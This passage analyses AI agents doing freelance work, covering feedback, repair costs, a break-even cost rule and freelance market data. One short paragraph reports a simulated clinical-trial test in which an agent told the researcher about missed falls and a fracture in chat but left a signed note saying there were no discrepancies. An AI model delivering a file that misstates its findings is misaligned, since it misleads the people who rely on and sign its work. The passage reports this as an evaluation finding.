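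When agents do ask questions, they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) used simulated users who left some requirements out of their requests. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. On information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% when the request had included it from the start. Clients are therefore better off writing down everything that matters than counting on the agent to ask.

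Timing may matter too. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of professional desktop work, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave concrete corrections and worse when the user interrupted them midway. A client who thinks of a small change while the agent is working may get a better result by requesting it after the first version is done.

### Upwork's test of expert feedback

The most direct evidence on feedback between attempts comes from Upwork. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 322 fixed-price, single-milestone jobs that clients had posted there and paid freelancers to complete. Expert freelancers checked that each posting contained everything the work required and no personal information, and another expert confirmed each selection. This removed most jobs that would have needed clarification.

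For each job, an expert then wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria and labeled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Each criterion had to be something a person could verify in a minute or two, such as whether a spreadsheet lists every bank on a certain website. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion. (Upwork's results page describes a stricter rule, under which the work has to meet all the criteria.)

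The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. When an agent failed, it got its work back with an expert's verdict and comments on each criterion, and tried again. The experts spent an average of 20 minutes on each round of review, according to VentureBeat. The table shows the results after one round of feedback, with job counts inferred from the published rates.

| Model | Complete without help | Complete after feedback | Failed jobs retried | Jobs gained |
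|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% (128) | 51.2% (165) | 159 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% (64) | 32.3% (104) | 222 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% (63) | 33.5% (108) | 237 | 45 |

Upwork advertised these results as a gain of "up to 70%". That figure is GPT-5's gain relative to the 63 jobs it completed alone, which rose to 108 with help. Across all 322 jobs, the gain was 14 percentage points, and GPT-5 still failed two-thirds of them. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most jobs both with and without help, but its relative gain was only 29%. Relative gains look largest for weak agents. An agent that completed 80% of the jobs alone could gain at most 25%, even if feedback fixed every failure.

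Each additional completed job also takes more than 20 minutes of human effort, because most reviews didn't lead to a completed job. At 20 minutes each, reviewing Claude Sonnet 4's 159 failures would take 53 hours. Those reviews led to 37 more completed jobs, which works out to about 1.4 hours of expert time per job. For the other two models, it was about 1.8 hours. Checking the second attempts would add to that time. Budgets for 90% of these jobs were between $10 and $200.

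### Was it the feedback or the second try?

Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry the same jobs without feedback, so they can't separate the value of the comments from the value of another attempt. The second attempt alone could account for much of the gain. In METR's repeated runs of software tasks, GPT-5 completed some of the longer tasks only some of the time and always failed about as many others. If it succeeded half the time on the first group, a retry would complete one in six of the tasks it had failed on the first attempt. In Upwork's test, retries with feedback completed 18% to 23% of failed jobs. The two tests differ too much to settle the matter, but a client with a cheap agent could reasonably try a second run before paying for an expert's comments, though someone would still have to notice that the first run had failed.

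The test's design may also have limited the gains. The agents had no web access, although at least two of the five sample jobs on Upwork's site require it, and an expert's comments are little use to an agent that can't look anything up. One client, for example, wanted marketing contacts at American app companies. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that the agent failed that job both alone and with an expert's guidance.

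In another sample job, however, a client wanted a medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later, but the rubric requires a specific title and several mentions of a specific doctor. An agent that hadn't seen the rubric would probably pass only after an expert revealed those requirements, so some of the feedback may have only supplied missing information. The paper is ambiguous about whether the agents saw the rubric before their first attempt.

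The samples for each type of work are too small to guide a client. Claude Sonnet 4's most impressive improvement, from 64% to 93% in data science, was from 9 to 13 of 14 jobs. In engineering and architecture, which had 91 jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 33% to 56%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 56% to 60%.

Upwork chose simple jobs to give the agents a fair chance. Virtually all of them cost less than $500, and such jobs account for less than 6% of client spending on the platform, according to Upwork's announcement. Meeting a rubric's criteria is also easier than satisfying a client, because the criteria leave out taste and polish. The 51.2% therefore can't be compared with Fable 5's 15.8% on the RLI, and it doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 4 was the better freelancer.

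Upwork also earns its money from human work, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need people. It chose easy jobs, which reduced the agents' need for help, but it also chose very basic agents, which increased that need. All the reviewers had top ratings on the platform, and nobody tested whether an ordinary client's comments would help as much.

Yi and colleagues published their test in November 2025, about seven months before Fable 5 appeared. A stronger model should complete more of these jobs alone, which leaves fewer for a person to correct or finish. It may also make better use of a person's comments. The test can't show which effect is larger.

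### People working with newer models

No published test seems to measure Fable 5 or a later model working with a person on freelance jobs. The evidence for Fable 5 is anecdotal. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes making several games, each with one vague request followed by a couple of short prompts such as "make it better". Mollick was happy with the results, but a paying client usually wants a particular game and can't accept whatever the model produces, as someone trying it out can.

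The closest study of newer models covers professionals doing their own work. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded the screens of 50 people from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and sound designers, in two sessions of about an hour each. Most used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a few used Claude Opus 5, and all could add other AI tools. Of the 692 pieces of AI output the researchers traced, the professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

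These figures look far better than Fable 5's score on the RLI, but they measure pieces of a project. A typical session had about five steps. If each step produced one piece, and each piece had an independent 65.9% chance of being usable without changes, all five would be usable only 12% of the time. A model can therefore help with most steps and still rarely deliver a whole project that needs no human work.

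The 65.9% figure is probably a little too high as well. The researchers counted a rejection only when someone clearly rejected the output, so they may have missed output that people quietly ignored. Most participants were already very familiar with AI, and the researchers encouraged them to use the agent often.

The recordings also show what work the people did. One architect asked Claude for a room layout and liked how it divided the space, but then rebuilt the walls in the design program Revit to fix the route between the lobby and the storage area. Claude helped a sound designer less at first. It spent almost 20 minutes analyzing a promotional video and 10 more on a fragment of it, and by then the designer had finished most of the other work. Claude became more useful when the designer made smaller requests, such as for a specific sound effect.

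It would help if the agent could flag the parts a person should check. Hayati and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting what the professionals would do with each piece. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that the professionals would use 71% of the pieces they in fact rejected. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better overall but were also weak at predicting rejections.

### Repairing the files

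When another attempt won't help, a person can take over the files. How much of the AI's work they can keep depends partly on the format. A designer may have to redraw a flat picture to correct it, but can change one shape in a vector drawing and leave the rest alone. Fable 5 builds its graphics with code or other programs, so it may leave a designer more to work with than an image generator would. For example, a 3D artist might be able to remodel the crude prongs on the engagement ring and keep the band.

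*Tendem* (2025) tests a service from Toloka, a company that sells data and human expertise for AI. An AI agent does the routine work, and a human expert steps in to correct or continue it. Toloka ordered 94 tasks modeled on common freelance jobs from its own service, from Upwork freelancers and from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Independent reviewers, who didn't know the source of each result, rated 74.5% of the service's results as good, compared with 53.2% for the freelancers and 40.4% for ChatGPT Agent.

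The test favored Toloka in some ways. The cheapest acceptable freelancer was hired for each task, and only one reviewer rated each result. The 34-point gap between ChatGPT Agent and Toloka's service doesn't measure the experts' contribution alone, because the service uses a different agent. The tasks were mostly research, spreadsheets and marketing text, which are easier to repair than an animation.

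Toloka's costs suggest that repair is hard to price in advance. The median task cost $32 with its service and $50 with a freelancer. But the service's average was $69, compared with $48 for freelancers, because a few tasks needed a lot of expert time. A client who budgets for the typical repair will occasionally get one that costs far more than hiring a person from the start.

### The market for cleanup work

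Many clients now pay for such repairs after the work is done. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarizes a September 2026 Guardian article based on internal data from the marketplace Freelancer.com. Listings for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. If 10,760 is the June 2026 figure, the August 2025 figure was about 5,750. Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing.

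The count includes listings tagged with phrases such as "AI hallucination" and "AI error". Some of those may come from software companies that want to fix a chatbot, which is a different kind of job. A listing also doesn't mean anyone took the work. Upwork reported that jobs fixing AI output rose 70% in a year, and Fiverr reported that searches for "AI cleanup" grew more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026, presumably from a very small number. The three marketplaces measured different things, but all three figures went up.

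Cleanup work can increase even as the models improve. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the failure rate on the RLI fell from about 84% to 59%. If clients gave the newer model more than about 1.4 times as many jobs, the number of failed deliverables would grow.

Freelancers complain that clients expect the repairs to be quick and cheap. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down an offer of about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each to take about 15 minutes. At Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour, $500 would pay for a little more than half an hour per picture, about twice the client's estimate. But Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours fixing each card of a tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. At that pace, the children's book would have paid between $11 and $19 an hour. Clients and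 freelancers disagree mainly about how long the work takes, which is hard for a client to judge from a picture that looks nearly finished.

AI-generated logos can need repair too. Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* cites the illustrator Lisa Carstens, who told NBC News about fixing fuzzy ones. Matt Barrie, head of Freelancer.com, told The Guardian that preparing a draft for commercial use can use up the time and money the client saved by using AI. Barrie's company profits from such repairs, but freelancers who refuse them say much the same. McConnell has told a client that some AI work was beyond fixing.

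### Taking responsibility

Some clients need a person to take responsibility for the files, even when the files are fine. A structural engineer who signs a drawing, or an accountant who signs a tax return, is liable for its contents. A client can also refuse to pay a freelancer for bad work or ask for it to be redone. Fable 5 can redo the work, but Anthropic charges for both attempts.

The person who signs off on the work can't rely on the agent's own summary of it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulated clinical trial in which an agent takes over from a weaker model. The weaker model has written a note that reports no discrepancies, and the lead researcher is about to sign it. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the researcher in the chat about two missed falls and an unreported fracture, but didn't change the note. Claude Fable 5.1 corrected the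 records and rewrote the note. This is a single scenario, but it shows that an agent can report errors accurately in the chat and still leave them in the file it delivers.

Signing a draft therefore takes an expert more time than commenting on it, because the expert has to look for every fault, including what the agent left out, and can't stop after finding the main ones. That may be why the lawyers whom Hayati and colleagues recorded modified 41% of the AI's output, about twice the share in any other field.

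### What remains for the freelancer

Upwork presents the need for oversight as good for freelancers. Andrew Rabinovich, its chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that agents will automate simpler tasks and the remaining jobs will become more complex, so freelancers will earn more. Upwork (2026) reports that AI makes work that depends on judgment more valuable and puts pressure on work that consists of following instructions. The report draws on a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers and the company's own data.

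The same facts support a gloomier reading, in which freelancers still get hired but lose most of their hours. If an agent's draft cuts a job of 11.5 hours, the RLI's median, to three hours of correction, freelancers as a group would need almost four times as many jobs, or a much higher hourly rate, to earn as much as before. Clients who think of correction as a quick touch-up are unlikely to offer that rate.

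Even expert review may not pay much. The freelancers who reviewed the agents' work for Upwork had together earned more than $1 million on the platform over 96,000 hours. Unless the total is well above $1 million, they averaged $10 to $20 an hour, despite having the best possible ratings. That may be a good wage where many of them live, and the average covers all their past work, but it doesn't suggest that expert judgment is already well paid.

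The gloomier reading fits simple jobs better, because a short correction can save most of them. It fits badly where repair takes as long as starting over, since the client saves nothing by beginning with an agent and a freelancer can reasonably insist on doing the whole job. For most work in between, oversight probably preserves a smaller role for the freelancer. It may also make that role harder to enter, because people learn to correct designs by first making simple ones, and clients hand those jobs to agents first.

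Freelancers disagree about how long the correction work will last. Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. A Spanish graphic designer expects AI to match her at logos and packaging in another year or two. McConnell thinks someone will still have to catch AI mistakes that an untrained person would miss. Van Linda stopped taking cleanup jobs in late 2025 and says clients unhappy with AI pictures now come to him for hand-drawn ones.

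## Comparing the cost with hiring a freelancer

The test's figures suggest that cost may be an obstacle, though the short news items about Claude Fable 5's record did not mention it. CAIS capped the model's spending at $150 per RLI project. The median payment to a freelancer was $200 per project, and about five out of six of the model's attempts failed.

### What a run costs

The $150 limit, like the $50 limit for the other models, is a maximum, not an average. CAIS has not published what the runs cost.

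CAIS wrote that Fable 5 needed the larger budget "for most projects to finish without hitting the cap". Taken literally, this means that fewer than half would have finished within $50, so a typical run cost between $50 and $150. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and most Opus 4.8 runs presumably stayed under $50. If the two models used about the same number of tokens, a typical Fable 5 run cost less than $100. A range of $50 to $100 is therefore a reasonable guess, but it depends on the wording of one sentence.

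Finance.ua's *Чи здатний штучний інтелект замінити фрілансерів*, which relays a Washington Post article, gives the cost of one run from the first round of testing, in 2025. A game cost $1,485 from a human developer and less than $30 from Claude Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The limit was then $30 per project, so "less than $30" may mean only that the run stayed within it. The article also describes a game, apparently the same one, that was playable but ignored the brewing theme the client had asked for. A client who wanted a game about brewing would still have had to pay the developer.

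### When trying the agent first saves money

Suppose a client gives a job to the agent first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. Let F be the freelancer's price, a the cost of the run, r the cost of reviewing the result, and p the chance that the result is acceptable.

Without the agent, the client pays F. With the agent, the client always pays a + r, and also pays F whenever the agent fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is a + r + (1 − p)F. This is lower than F only if

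a + r < pF.

The RLI's median project costs $200 and Fable 5's success rate is 15.8%, so pF is 0.158 × $200, or about $32. If running the agent and checking its work cost more than that, the client would do better on average to hire the freelancer straight away. The table gives the same limit for other prices and models. The $633 row uses the average price of an RLI project.

| Freelancer's price | Fable 5 (15.8%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) | Fable 5.2 (41.3%) |
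|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $8 | $11 | $21 |
| $200 | $32 | $43 | $83 |
| $633 | $100 | $135 | $261 |

At $50 to $100 a run, Fable 5 is too expensive for the median job, even without counting the cost of reviewing the result. To break even, it would need jobs priced at about $316 to $633, or about $950 if the run used the full $150. If Fable 5.2's runs cost the same, it would break even at about $121 to $242, which is close to the price of the median job. But the cost of the runs that produced its 41.3% score is unknown.

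Reviewing the work can easily use up the rest of the money. The RLI's evaluators took 11.4 minutes per project in 2025, which would cost about $8 if the client's time is worth $40 an hour. An hour of checking would cost $40, more than the whole allowance for a $200 job with Fable 5.

By the same arithmetic, a weaker model can be the better value. Fable 5's success rate on the projects was 7.5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, which is worth $15 on a $200 job. If a Fable 5 run costs over $15 more than an Opus 4.8 run, the client is better off with Opus 4.8. In the worst case, with every run at its limit, each acceptable result would have cost $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5.

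If a trial has given a client a rough success rate for a particular kind of work, the client should use that rate. At 60%, the allowance for a $200 job is $120, so even a fairly expensive run makes sense. At 5%, the allowance is only $10, which is too little to justify almost any run. Setting a smaller budget also lowers the cost, but would probably lower the success rate too. CAIS plans to study how results change with spending.

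### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the money lost on a failed attempt, but the client also loses time. RLI runs could take up to 24 hours, and the freelancer can't start until someone has rejected the result. If a client would pay $20 to avoid that delay, the delay adds an expected cost of $17 per job at Fable 5's failure rate, which reduces the $32 allowance to $15. For a client with no deadline, the allowance stays at $32.

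Some of the agent's rejected drafts are still useful to a freelancer. If rejected drafts reduced the freelancer's price by 10% on average, the client would save another $17 on the median job, enough to offset the cost of the delay. But the average saving could be zero or negative, because a freelancer may need at least as long to repair a bad draft as to start again.

Undetected errors can cost much more. Suppose the client misses one in every 20 bad deliverables, and each one missed does $500 of damage before a freelancer redoes the work. That adds about $21 per job, or two-thirds of the allowance. A flawed birthday invitation does almost no damage, while a wrong measurement in a floor plan could cost far more than $500. Freelancers also make mistakes, so only the difference between the damage from Fable 5's errors and the damage from a freelancer's should be counted.

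Hiring a freelancer also costs more than the freelancer's price, because the client has to write a posting, read proposals and check the finished files. The client avoids this work when the agent succeeds. If the work is worth $60, a $200 job costs $260 in total, and the allowance for Fable 5 rises to $41. This favors using Fable 5 most for small jobs, where finding a freelancer can take longer than the job itself.

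The most questionable assumption is that the model succeeds equally often whatever the project's price. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded mostly on cheap projects, so the rule would have allowed spending an average of about $16 per project, although the agent's successes were worth only about $8 per project. If Fable 5's successes were as concentrated in cheap jobs, the allowance for an average project would be about $48 instead of $100.

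The discount is probably smaller for Fable 5. The 2025 figure comes from only six successes, and CAIS found in July that the success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and length is closely related to price. But CAIS did not give a price-weighted score with those results, so a client with a $2,000 project shouldn't assume that a 15.8% chance of success makes it worth spending $316 on attempts.

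### Whom clients hired after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms record whom clients hire, but not whether clients do this calculation. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

The study scores each kind of work on its exposure to AI, using an earlier estimate of the share of tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time at equal quality. Translation scores highest. Siddiq and Zhang then compared how demand changed in more and less exposed work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of contracts fell by about 7% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters of the data.

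According to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026), an earlier study found a much steeper drop in demand for freelance writing, roughly 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers from Imperial College London, Harvard Business School and the German Institute for Economic Research examined nearly two million postings across 61 countries. The two results are compatible because the earlier study counted new postings for writing, while the other counted contracts won by established freelancers across all kinds of work.

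Siddiq and Zhang mainly asked what clients look for in a freelancer. They trained a statistical model to predict each person's number of contracts from their profile, then measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined importance of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

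Demand also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Higher-priced freelancers used to get more work than lower-priced ones, and by the last four quarters that lead had shrunk by about 8% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The 8% is a change in the gap between the two groups, although UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes it as an increase in contracts for cheaper freelancers.

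Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, and so see less reason to pay for experience. If that's right, Fable 5 also has to compete with cheaper freelancers who use AI themselves. If one of them will do a $200 job for $120, the most a client should spend trying Fable 5 first falls from $32 to $19.

The sample has gaps that could bias the result in either direction. It includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. If clients switched to freelancers who joined later, that would look like lost demand. The sample also leaves out people who lost so much work that they closed their accounts, which would make the loss look smaller.

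The comparison group is a bigger problem for Fable 5. Logo design, graphic design and music production all have an exposure score of zero, according to UCLA Anderson Review, because the scores measure what a language model can do by itself. The RLI tests these kinds of work. If clients had begun giving logo work to AI, demand would have fallen in the group the study treats as unaffected, and the study would have underestimated AI's effect.

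### Larger projects and fewer small ones

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork released on November 10, 2026, examined how demand for freelance work changed as AI use grew, including what clients pay for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers. Fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than those of other postings of the same type and month. For hourly work related to AI, posted rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

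Clients therefore seem to be ordering larger projects rather than paying more per hour. These are associations, and an AI-related project may be larger because it involves building software. Both companies also benefit from the finding, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts. The price comparison also leaves out jobs that clients did with ChatGPT instead of posting.

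Neither study's price data include Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March, and OpenAI and Upwork's price and hours data end in April. Even with newer data, Fable 5's effect would be hard to isolate. It was one of several strong models on sale, it was offline for nearly 19 days soon after its release, and Anthropic had replaced it by the autumn. Freelance platforms can tell when a client stops posting jobs, but not which model, if any, now does the work.

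The figures that extend past June show a smaller market in which each buyer spends more. Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in the year to September 2026, down from 3.3 million, while spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373, IT Business Net reports. Multiplying buyers by spending per buyer gives a total of about $1.09 billion for the earlier year and $0.90 billion for the later one. This 18% fall contradicts the article's comment that the money hasn't vanished.

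Upwork held up better. Its transactions fell about 4% in the second quarter, to $966 million. It still lowered its 2026 revenue forecast by about $35 million at the midpoint, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Management expected AI to automate work faster and the labor market not to improve. Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search, so AI can't account for the whole decline.

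Small and simple jobs are disappearing fastest. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects, according to Huxiu. Many cheap jobs consist of text, for which a chatbot costs almost nothing and the client can check the answer in two minutes. This makes a chatbot worth trying on them, even though the break-even rule leaves more room for trying an agent on expensive jobs. If a $50 product description has a 60% chance of being usable, trying the chatbot first saves nearly $30 on average. Trying Fable 5 on a $50 logo saves nothing if the job needs a long run.

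Demand has grown for some work that AI makes cheaper to produce. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on almost 125,000 contracts that the Polish platform Useme processed in the year to September 2026. Copywriting contracts fell by 12% and translation by 14%, but graphic design rose by 4% and video production by more than two-thirds. AI speeds up video editing, and clients responded by ordering more of it. The median copywriting job was worth 22% more than a year earlier, but the median can rise without anyone being paid more if the cheapest jobs disappear.

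Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year but earnings per contract fell by 13%, so clients spent about 65% more on this work overall. Contracts in which experts use AI within an established profession grew by 72%, and earnings there rose by 22%.

The most direct evidence that companies replace outside workers with AI comes from interviews. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that economists from Anthropic's employment research spoke to people at 58 American companies, all Anthropic customers. Nine had cut back on contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer service staff. One financial company had let go well over 100 foreign contractors who processed data or wrote software. Only two of the 58 had eliminated a type of job because of automation and laid someone off.

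The economists' explanation is that a company can outsource work only if it can describe it precisely, and that description also makes the work easier to give to an AI. This applies to much freelance work too. The companies were not a random sample, though, so nine out of 58 is not an estimate for companies in general. The cuts also seem to have affected ongoing contracts more than single projects like those in the RLI.

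### Can new work keep up?

In July, Clark asked what will happen to online employment when the RLI score reaches 80%. People will find new tasks that AI can't do, but Clark doubts there will be enough of these tasks. To keep finding work, people would have to develop new advantages faster than AI systems gain abilities and learn to use the same software that people use. Clark bets that they won't, and expects companies with few or no people to take over parts of the economy.

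Suppose every client tried the agent first and hired a freelancer only if it failed. At Fable 5's success rate, freelancers would get 84% of the jobs, so clients would need to order about 1.2 times as much work for freelancers to keep as many jobs as before. At Fable 5.2's success rate, freelancers would get 59% of the jobs and clients would need to order about 1.7 times as much work. At a success rate of 80%, freelancers would get 20% and clients would need to order about 5 times as much. Useme's video contracts grew in one year by about the amount needed at Fable 5.2's success rate, but its copywriting and translation contracts shrank.

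Freelancers would keep more than these shares for now, because an agent run still costs too much to be worth trying on many cheap design jobs. They would keep less if runs got cheaper or succeeded more often. At a success rate of 80%, a client could spend up to $160 on running the agent and checking its work for a $200 job, and the attempt would still be worthwhile.

Clark co-founded Anthropic and has a stake in its models' success, but the scores since July support the part of the bet about AI. The best reported result rose from about 16% to 41.3% in four months. There is no comparable measure of how quickly people find new paid work. That work would also have to be something the models can't do, or clients would soon give it to the models too.
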